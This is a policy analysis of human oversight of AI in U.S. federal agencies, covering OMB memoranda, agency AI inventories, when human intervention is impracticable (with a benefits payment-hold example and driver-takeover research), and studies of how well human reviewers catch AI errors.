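The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft Copilot AI assistants at a national laboratory. Removing their label may have been a sensible correction, since a general office assistant does not usually decide anything about the public. But it also ended the department's duty to apply the minimum practices to them. The timing makes it difficult to tell whether the department was correcting a mistake or avoiding that duty, and a published reason would help clarify this.

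DHS did not publish its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that DHS explained some downgrades but not others. DHS said it downgraded a facial recognition search of visa records because the search was not a principal basis for any decision. It did not explain why it downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it erased the safeguard information it had previously published. DHS raised the label to high-impact for Answer Engine, a tool the Transportation Security Administration uses in screening, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

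Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, moved a licence-plate tool from operational back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. According to FedScoop, the tool had been operational since September 2025. The agency also deleted the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress".

The inventory therefore shows which label an agency chose, and sometimes why, but it does not reliably show whether people are protected.

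### From "high-impact" to "may not act alone"

An AI use can be high-impact without requiring a person to approve each action. The valve is high-impact, but it has to close without waiting for an operator. Conversely, an AI-drafted job announcement is usually not high-impact in OPM's view, but separate personnel rules still require an official to adopt it before use.

An agency therefore has a second decision to make for each action the system can take. M-25-21 does not provide a test for it. Four considerations from the rules and arguments above are useful:

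- Severity: how much harm a wrong action would do.
- Reversibility: whether the agency can undo the harm, and how quickly.
- Discretion: how far the action depends on judgement about one person's circumstances.
- Ability to object: whether the person can challenge the action before it does harm.

The payment-hold system needs a separate answer for each action. Suppose the agency also considers letting it end benefits.

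| | Flag the claim | Suspend the payment | End the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | An investigation, but no loss of money yet | Possibly no money for food or rent | Loss of all future payments |
| Reversibility | The agency can delete the flag | Back payment restores the money but not a lost home | The claimant may have to appeal or apply again |
| Discretion | Limited: the system ranks claims by likely fraud | Some: officials must weigh suspicion against hardship | Extensive: someone must decide what the claimant did and intended |
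| Ability to object | The claimant has little to challenge yet | Often only after the payment stops | Adequate only if the agency hears the claimant first |
| May the AI act alone? | Yes, with monitoring | Only for short holds that do not threaten basic needs | No |

Flagging is the easiest of the three, but it still needs oversight. If the system flags claimants from one ethnic group far more often than others, they face more investigations even if they never lose a payment. Nobody would notice this from a single file, so the agency has to monitor the pattern across all claims. The answer also changes if investigators suspend almost every flagged claim, much as a low score almost always led to refusal in the SCHUFA case.

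Ending a benefit is also a fairly clear case. The woman who receives her sister's payments could explain the arrangement in one phone call, and *Goldberg* suggests that the agency should hear from her before stopping the money if she depends on it.

Suspension is the difficult case because the harm varies so much between claimants. The agency could divide the claims before deciding who reviews them.

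Example

Of the 600 claims the system flags each day, 150 belong to people who rely on the benefit for food or rent. The agency requires an official to decide those cases. Its ten officials now have 28 minutes for each file instead of seven, which may be enough to call the claimant. The system suspends the other 450 payments automatically, for no more than five working days.

To divide cases this way, the agency must know who depends on the benefit, and its records may be wrong. It also needs more staff to hear objections from the other 450 claimants, because the ten officials have no time left. If it cannot find the staff, it should suspend fewer payments.

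The agency also has to look at what happens after each action. Suppose the system suspends a payment, sends a letter and closes the case automatically if the claimant does not reply within 30 days. Even if the AI is only authorised to suspend payments, this process ends the benefit of people who don't reply because they have moved house, are in hospital or cannot read the letter. An agency that doesn't allow its AI to end benefits alone would need an official to decide those cases before they close.

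## When immediate human intervention is impracticable

An agency might let its AI act on its own to close a valve because there is too little time for a person to step in, and to impose short payment holds because there are too many files for people to review. What the agency must do next depends partly on whether both obstacles make human intervention "impracticable," a word OMB did not define in either memorandum.

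OMB also used the term loosely. Vought told agencies to publish their AI code "where practicable", which could refer to cost and convenience as well as possibility. Young described consulting the target of a fraud investigation as "impractical", presumably because it would warn the suspect.

The test below is a reconstruction from the memoranda, engineering practice and the two examples. OMB has not adopted it. An agency would ask four questions:

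1. How much time is there before the harm occurs?
2. How much time does a person need to intervene, including any delay in the equipment?
3. If the person needs longer than that, what is the cause?
4. Could the agency change the process so that a person has enough time?

Intervention is impracticable only if the person needs too long and the agency has no reasonable way to change that.

### Time needed and time left

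A person who intervenes has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Equipment adds its own delay, because an alarm takes time to arrive and a valve takes time to move. Intervention is therefore possible only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act + system delay < time left before harm

Research on driving divides the task in a similar way. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* lists perception, cognition, decision-making and response, which a driver must complete within a "time budget".

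Example

The valve must close within 8 seconds, but an operator at the water plant needs 30: 5 to notice the alarm, 20 to compare the sensor readings, and 5 to decide and press the button. Even without comparing the readings, the operator would need 10 seconds. If the valve itself takes 2 seconds to close, the operator has only 6.

Training might save a few seconds, but it would have to remove almost three-quarters of the time.

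How long an operator has to intervene depends on what they are trying to do. They have less than 8 seconds to approve the closure, but they have until the reserve tank runs out to reopen the valve after a false alarm. If the tank lasts two hours, a 30-second delay is easily short enough.

It is therefore impracticable for a human to approve the closure, but operators can still intervene afterwards. An agency should make separate findings on whether a human can approve, stop or reverse an action. A single finding for the valve that "human intervention is impracticable" would excuse the agency from intervening even where its operators can.

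### How long people take to respond

Human takeover from automation has been studied most in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers and defined takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

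One cited analysis covered 520 cases from the literature in which drivers took over from automated vehicle systems. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another 1,143 cases, reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and tended to respond more slowly when doing mentally demanding tasks.

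Planning around an average is risky because a substantial minority of drivers take much longer.

Example

Suppose a plant tests 20 operators in unannounced drills. Eighteen respond in 9 seconds and two take 39 seconds, so the average is 12. If operators have 25 seconds to prevent harm, one in ten would respond too late, even though the average is well within the limit.

A quick response may also be a bad one. Liang and colleagues found that drivers who have very little time to take over tend to overreact. More time improves the outcome up to a point, but a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long the particular driver will need to take over in that situation, and then adding a buffer.

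Most of any extra warning time adds to that buffer. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, cites earlier evidence that each additional second of warning lengthens takeover time by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Four more seconds of warning would therefore give drivers about three more seconds to spare.

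People can respond faster in experiments than they would at work. In a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants had a ten-minute practice drive. The request to take over then came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started and 7 seconds before a collision. The participants were busy with memory tasks but knew a request was coming, whereas a plant operator may go months without a real alarm.

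A warning can come too late for a person to act on it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that left their lane after reaching the limits of their automated steering. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds, so the drivers had almost no chance of responding in time. An agency would be wrong to count an alarm as human oversight without checking how long before the harm it sounds.

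An agency can use the same method, timing its own staff in realistic conditions, planning for the slower ones and leaving a margin. It should not copy these figures, because most drivers have practised steering for years, whereas interpreting an unusual set of sensor readings may take far longer.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this reasoning in its rules for approving cars. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate at up to 130 km/h on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

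| Situation | What the car does | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| The system will soon need the driver, for example because of roadworks | Asks the driver to take over, keeps driving and strengthens the warning within 4 seconds | Take over |
| The driver does not respond | Begins to slow to a stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request | Still take over |
| The car or the system has a severe failure | May begin to stop immediately | Take over, if the failure allows |
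| A collision is imminent | Brakes hard or swerves immediately | Try to switch the system off, though it may delay this until the danger has passed |

The rule in the last row is unusual because it lets a machine briefly resist the person whose commands it must normally follow. When a collision is a second away, a startled driver who grabs the wheel may make things worse.

When the need for the driver is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. It needs another 160 metres or so to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for this manoeuvre. The request must therefore come at least 520 metres before the exit.

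An agency can count back from the time the harm would occur in the same way. It has to reserve time for the automatic action as well as for the person's response, or the system will still be waiting for that response when it should have acted.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs help. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A control room could similarly ask the operator on duty to confirm every few minutes that they are at the desk.

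A UN forum adopted newer rules for fully self-driving cars in June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that a system poses "no unreasonable risk", monitor its performance continuously and store safety data.

### Four causes to keep apart

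Agencies may give the same explanation, that a person could not have stepped in, for four different problems. The remedies are different too.

| Cause | Example | Would more staff help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The valve must close within 8 seconds | No | Automatic action, or equipment that gives the operator more time |
| Lost communication | A storm cuts the link between a dam and its control room | Only if they are at the dam | A second link, or an action agreed beforehand |
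| Too many cases | A system blocks 2 million suspicious logins an hour | Not in any realistic number | Automatic action within limits, and quick help for people who are locked out |
| Too few staff | Six officials receive 12,000 payment-hold files a month | Yes | Fewer holds, or holds that do less harm |

**Lost communication** can prevent intervention even when there is plenty of time. If the water behind the dam takes six hours to reach a dangerous level, an operator has time to decide whether to open a gate, but can't do so if the alarm never arrives. The agency has to decide beforehand what the gate should do if the link fails. It should also ask why there is only one link. A second may cost little compared with a flood, so an agency that chose not to install one has a weak claim that intervention was impracticable.

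**Too many cases** and **too few staff** are harder to separate, because both involve a long queue. They differ in whether a workforce of realistic size could clear it. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each of the 2 million blocked logins, the agency would need about 16,700 people working without a break, even if every login could wait an hour. No agency could employ that many people for this task, but reviewing the payment hold would take far fewer.

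### The payment-hold workload

Example

An official needs 30 minutes to read a flagged file, check the bank records and call the claimant. Reviewing 12,000 files a month therefore takes 6,000 hours. After leave, training and meetings, each official has about 130 hours a month for files, so the agency needs about 46 officials.

It used to have ten, but budget cuts have left it with six. Between them they have 780 hours a month, or 3.9 minutes per file. If they spent the full 30 minutes on each file, they would finish 1,560 a month and leave 10,440 unread.

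Forty more reviewers at $120,000 a year each would cost $4.8 million a year. The agency may not have the money, and Congress may be the only source. More money could solve this problem, but it would not let an operator study the valve's sensors in 8 seconds.

The shortage also does not force the agency to suspend anyone's payments, because the agency can pay the 10,440 claimants whose files nobody has read. If it suspends their payments instead, honest claimants will go without money because of the shortage.

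### "We just don't have the resources anymore"

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop. He said AI tools would have to do the work "and then report back to us" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

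Rojas attached conditions. He would let AI agents run without a person only if:

- the agents had "minimal privileges, minimal role";
- the agency had a very good framework for managing risk;
- it had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between them and the outside; and
- it monitored the networks and tools continuously, using "zero-trust" principles, under which a network checks each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside.

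He also wanted the country to agree on some rules for AI, and pointed to railways and nuclear energy as examples of good regulation.

Like the operating limits of the second position, these conditions restrict what an agent can reach and do. They suit a security lead, who has to protect networks and data, but they would do less to protect a benefit claimant, because a system could stay within its privileges, pass every network check and still suspend the wrong person's payment.

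One official's remarks at a conference do not establish department policy, and he gave no figures to verify the shortage. Other officials at the event were more cautious. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop because of the security threat AI poses. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences".

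### Whether a staff shortage counts

Rojas did not cite OMB's footnote on urgent automatic action, but another agency might cite it to justify acting without enough reviewers. The footnote can be read in two ways.

On the broad reading, a staff shortage can make human approval impracticable. In ordinary English, a task is impracticable when the people responsible lack the means to do it. OMB presented its safety mechanism only as an example, and Vought told agencies to keep risk management proportionate. A manager who cannot hire anyone without new funding is no more able to review 12,000 files than the valve's operator is to read the sensors.

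On the narrow reading, the footnote covers only actions that would come too late if they waited for a person, so a staff shortage alone does not qualify. An agency that lacks the resources for a required safeguard should use the waiver rule, which deals with impediments to critical operations. If a staff shortage counted under the footnote, the agency could avoid the written risk assessment, yearly certification and public summary that come with a waiver.

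Young's memorandum offers some support for the narrow reading. In it, Young told agencies to let people opt out of AI decisions "where practicable", and separately allowed a waiver where offering the opt-out would cause the agency "undue hardship", so hardship and impracticability were apparently meant to be different. This carries limited weight, because the passage concerns a different safeguard and Vought has rescinded the memorandum.

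The narrow reading is better, mainly because the broad reading gives agencies an incentive to cut their reviewers. An agency could then cite the lack of reviewers as the reason it doesn't need them.

A waiver may also be hard to justify. M-25-21 requires "suitable" oversight, which does not always mean that an official must approve each file. An agency that keeps paying claimants until an official has reviewed their files may not need a waiver. An agency with six reviewers that wants to suspend 12,000 payments would have to explain why suspending fewer would seriously impede a critical operation. Paying benefits is clearly a critical operation, but it is harder to say the same of suspending them on suspicion.

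If the agency cannot provide suitable oversight or justify a waiver, it has to stop using the AI for this purpose. The Department of Labor told FedScoop in April 2026 that it had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet federal standards.

An agency's own rules may be more flexible. Under the terms described in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, staffing could be one reason for a waiver from the Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, but the department would still have to follow M-25-21.

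### Alternatives to try first

Young's memorandum also contained a useful principle about appeals. Where an agency could not practicably offer one, it had to create another form of human oversight. The same approach works for approval. Before an agency declares that a person cannot intervene, it should consider five changes:

1. Delay the effect. The agency tells the claimant what it suspects and suspends the payment only after 14 days. An official then has time to act and the claimant has time to explain. Delay does not reduce the number of files, so the queue will still grow if there are too few reviewers.
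2. Make the effect provisional. The payment continues until an official has reviewed the file, and the agency claims the money back if it finds fraud. It will never recover some of it.
3. Act on part of the payment. If the suspicion concerns a $200 housing supplement, the agency can hold the supplement and pay the other $700.
4. Review only the doubtful cases. Officials read the files with scores near the cutoff, where the system is least certain. This saves the most time, but it misses cases in which the system is confident and wrong. Officials should therefore also read a random sample of the other files, and the agency should not suspend payments simply because a file fell outside the review.
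5. Add staff. The agency can hire reviewers, borrow them from another office or pay overtime during a surge.

Combining these changes can turn an impossible workload into a merely expensive one.

Example

The agency keeps paying all 12,000 claimants and writes to ask them about the suspicious transactions. An official spends 5 minutes on each reply, which takes 1,000 hours. The replies settle 9,000 cases. The other 3,000 need the full 30 minutes, which adds 1,500 hours. The agency needs about 19 reviewers instead of 46.

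It still has only six, so it must find 13 more or flag fewer claims. But it can no longer say that reviewing every case would take more than a reasonable effort.

Some payments cannot continue during a review. If someone asks for a $50,000 emergency loan to be paid into an account opened the day before, the money may be gone within minutes of the transfer. An automatic hold is easier to defend in that case, provided an official looks at the file the next day, but the urgency justifies only the first day of the hold.

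Most of these changes would not work for the valve. Contaminated water would reach people during any delay, and a half-closed valve would let some of it through. An operator who checked only doubtful readings would still need 30 seconds for each. The closure can be provisional, because the operator can reopen the valve, but the valve has to close before the operator intervenes.

The valve cannot wait for approval because of how the plant is built, which an agency can sometimes change. If engineers added a tank that held the water for another 60 seconds before it reached anyone, the operator would have 68 seconds and need only 30. Approval would then be practicable, although the engineers might still prefer the valve to close automatically. If the tank would cost too much or take years to build, the agency should say so.

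### Recording the finding and repeating it

An agency that relies on impracticability should be able to show how it reached that conclusion. M-25-21 does not prescribe a separate document, but the impact assessment is a suitable place, since the official who accepts the risk has to sign it. The finding should include:

- the action, and whether the agency means that nobody can approve it, stop it or reverse it;
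- the harm, and how long it takes to occur;
- the measured response times of staff and equipment, including the slowest;
- the cause, and for a workload problem the number of cases, the minutes that each one needs and the staff hours available;
- the alternatives considered, what they would cost and why the agency rejected them;
- what people can still do, and who will do it; and
- the date on which the finding expires.

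The agency should write this finding before the system starts, because one written after an accident is much more likely to be an excuse. Regulation 157 similarly requires manufacturers to declare in advance which severe failures will cause the car to begin stopping immediately.

Vought requires agencies to update their impact assessments periodically but sets no fixed interval. Agencies must also plan to reassess after a significant modification, meaning a change in the AI or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Young had required a human review at least once a year, with new tests in real conditions. A year is also a sensible limit on how long a finding of impracticability can stand.

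Some changes should lead to a new finding sooner:

- The agency installs faster sensors, a second communication link or a holding tank.
- A drill or an incident shows that people respond faster or more slowly than the agency assumed.
- The number of cases or reviewers changes substantially.

If the payment-hold system flagged 1,500 claims a month instead of 12,000, the same six reviewers would have 31 minutes for each file. The agency could no longer cite a staff shortage, and would have to put an official back in charge of each hold or find another justification for leaving the decision to the system.

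## Whether human approval catches the AI's errors

If the payment-hold agency puts an official back in charge of each hold, honest claimants are safer only if she can tell wrong flags from right ones and has the authority and time to act on her judgement.

Two rates describe how well reviewers do this:

- Catch rate: the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- Wrong-override rate: the share of the system's right outputs that reviewers replace with wrong ones.

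In the invented three-month trial described earlier, reviewers released 100 of 400 honest claims, a catch rate of 25%, and 30 of 600 fraudulent ones, a wrong-override rate of 5%. An agency needs both figures, because an official who released every claim would have a catch rate of 100% but stop no fraud.

Example

Suppose the agency improves the system until only 10% of its 12,000 monthly flags are wrong. Without review, 1,200 honest people lose their payments each month. Reviewers release some of those payments, but they also release payments on 5% of the 10,800 fraudulent claims.

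| | Honest claimants still suspended | Fraudulent claims released | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Catch rate of 25% | 900 | 540 | 1,440 |
| Catch rate of 50% | 600 | 540 | 1,140 |
| Catch rate of 75% | 300 | 540 | 840 |

At a catch rate of 25%, the reviewers add more errors than they remove, but 300 fewer honest people go without money. Whether that is worth it depends on how the agency weighs a wrongful suspension against a fraudulent payment. Some studies count every error equally, so reviewers may have reduced wrongful suspensions even where a study found no improvement in accuracy.

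### Experiments with benefits staff

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the work of a benefits office, run in Los Angeles in mid-2025. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply, so they advise clients but do not decide claims. Thirty-one of them answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers deliberately made anywhere from none to 21 of the 45 suggestions wrong.

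Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions scored 70% on average, compared with 49% for those who worked alone. But these averages don't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. The figures below give the shares of right answers on the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
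|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that caseworkers replaced with the right answer, which was less than one in five. They also answered incorrectly 27% of the time when the suggestion was right. The easy questions should worry an agency most, because three-quarters of caseworkers could answer them without help, but a wrong suggestion led many of them to answer incorrectly.

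The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a poor one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with the better and worse chatbots.

The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so a caseworker with a policy manual might catch more errors. But she would also have a queue of clients, which the participants did not have.

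*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims wrote follow-up questions for 200 past claims. They had a language model's help in some weeks but not in others. The state's quality assurance staff then compared the drafts without knowing how each was produced. The model's help made no detectable difference to quality and saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

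All eight officials nevertheless rated the tool useful. The trial included no planted errors, so it did not measure how often officials catch the tool's errors, but it suggests that an agency should not rely on its staff's opinion of a tool to judge whether the tool improves their work.

### Experiments with doctors

Medical experiments have tested more directly how people respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

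Pathology experts in a more recent experiment were harder to sway. They judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments. But 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse.

Doctors may also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, and the difference may have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

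Later trials were more favourable to doctors and AI working together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In the 2025 trial, physicians using the model managed patients' care better but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether the doctor or the model gave the first opinion. The doctor and the model together did not automatically outperform the model alone in either trial.

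### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. They divided the professionals into three groups:

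- one group chose without AI;
- one had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality; and
- one had advice from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told participants whether their AI was the fair one or the generic one, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two AIs equally often. They favoured women when they had no AI, neither sex when they used the fair AI, and men when they used the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias over nationality.

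Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias, the tendency to follow it uncritically.

Frequent overrides do not prove that reviewers are correcting the right cases. An agency could easily mistake them for independent judgement, even though the system's bias might still be shifting the reviewers' decisions.

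### Earlier research

Researchers documented automation bias long before language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and traced the bias to how people divide their attention. This suggests that telling reviewers to be careful will not solve the problem.

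Automation bias includes both accepting wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing problems the system did not flag (an error of omission). In the payment-hold example, human approval can correct only errors of commission, because officials never see the claims the system does not flag.

According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, earlier research on human-AI teams showed that a person and an AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that when the AI is more accurate than the person, people tend to make its results worse. Evidence from real public services is more mixed.

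### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

Some of the best field evidence that human reviewers catch an AI's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a call. The system labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. The county later discovered that a software fault had made some of the scores wrong.

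*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the system should have shown. Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake.

Staff did much better when a score was too low. Among calls showing scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated calls, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff's suspicions seem to have been right.

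The payment-hold system makes the opposite mistake, because wrongful suspensions come from scores that are too high. The Allegheny evidence that staff catch this kind of error is weaker. Staff went ahead with most of the mistaken labels, and De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no clear sign that they corrected overestimates below the highest scores. The 43% of mistaken labels that staff did not follow is not a catch rate, since the intended score was only an estimate and some of those families may have needed a visit.

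De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did as well as they did because they could listen to the caller, could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected, and had done the job before the tool existed. An official who sees only the fraud score and the data behind it cannot listen to the person or check the original records, and staff who join after a tool arrives may never learn to decide without it. The study looked back at one county's records, so it could not test these explanations separately.

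### Judges and risk scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial at its bail hearings in which the judge saw a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in randomly chosen cases. The PSA scores an arrested person's risk from nine factors about age and criminal history. A formula then turned the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reported that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

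*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes updated interim data from the trial, covering 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, so seeing it had some influence, but not much. When the judge saw the recommendation, the judge rejected 162 of 335 proposals for cash bail but only 70 of 613 proposals for release.

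Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But the judge often overruled the PSA and tended to do better than the PSA would have done alone, particularly because the PSA recommended bail for people who would not have committed a crime if released. The result in this court is evidence against the pessimistic conclusion from earlier research.

The evidence is less reassuring in New York City, where an official assessment recommends whether to release people before trial. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments (first court appearances) from 2021 to 2023 and found that the assessment favoured release without bail in 88% of them. Judges followed such recommendations only about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's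 *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). The researchers concluded that the overrides caused unnecessary detention and widened racial disparities.

Judges also differ in how often they follow the tool's recommendations. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from a recommendation often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. The tool may already have weighed those facts correctly, in which case the judges counted them too heavily.

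An override can be unfair even when each judge has a reason for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human error had made some recommended sentences wrong. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

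These agreement rates don't measure how often human reviewers catch the AI's errors. A court cannot simply count the mistakes, because it cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released. The Dane County researchers chose at random when the judge saw the score, which let them compare error rates without knowing every outcome. *Triage Score* (2026) applies the same approach to a trial in Utah and takes into account the written accounts of the arrest that the judges had.

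### What changes the result

The experiments disagree partly because their conditions differed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An agency controls most of these conditions.

#### Workload and rare errors

Under time pressure, the pathology experts still switched from right answers to wrong ones about 7% of the time, but their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth.

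The Colorado trial gives a different reason to watch workload. Quality reviewers preferred the questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial in 56% of comparisons, and the questions the state had originally sent in 26%. The officials in the trial had no backlog, knew that researchers were watching, and may have been better than average. Officials who review AI output in a trial may therefore catch more errors than they would in their normal work.

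How often the system errs may also affect whether officials catch its errors. If 10% of flags are wrong, an official who reviews 60 flagged files a day sees about six wrong flags daily. If 1% are wrong, she sees about three a week and may stop expecting them. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so it did not test what happens when errors are that rare. In Los Angeles, caseworkers did not become noticeably warier of a chatbot that was wrong almost half the time, but they had only 45 questions in which to notice how often it erred.

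#### Explanations

Explanations may not be enough to help a reviewer catch an AI's errors. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* cites, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. The advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that participants in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

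Explanations can help if they make the output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance when checking an answer takes much less effort than working it out from scratch, and that they can increase it otherwise. For example, "This payment goes to an account in another person's name" gives an official something to ask the claimant about, whereas "This claim resembles past fraud" does not, even with a detailed chart.

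#### Deciding before seeing the score

Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, because the pathology experts had formed their own view first and still abandoned 38 correct answers.

The payment-hold agency would also have to change which files its officials receive. An official who knows the system flagged every file on her desk knows its recommendation, even if the score is hidden. The agency could mix in claims the system did not flag, so that she has to judge each file without that clue. Officials would have more files to read, but they might also find fraud that the system missed.

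#### Training

Experience helped the radiologists, but when the advice was wrong, even very experienced ones gave a wrong grade in more than half of cases. It helped less in Los Angeles, where years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Knowledge of the tool may also matter. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when its answers were wrong, and those who knew more about chatbots did better.

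These findings support training that includes practice on known errors, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. Staff would learn from a presentation that automation bias exists, but they would not get practice at spotting a wrong fraud score.

#### Authority and incentives

A reviewer who spots an error may still let it through if correcting it takes more work than ignoring it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a workshop about Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any disagreement with the tool in a report to quality assurance staff.

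Allegheny County also made disagreement harder by requiring a supervisor's approval, yet staff closed a third of the "mandatory" calls. An extra step does not always stop reviewers from disagreeing, but an agency should at least make agreeing and disagreeing equally burdensome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and ensuring that an override does not damage anyone's career.

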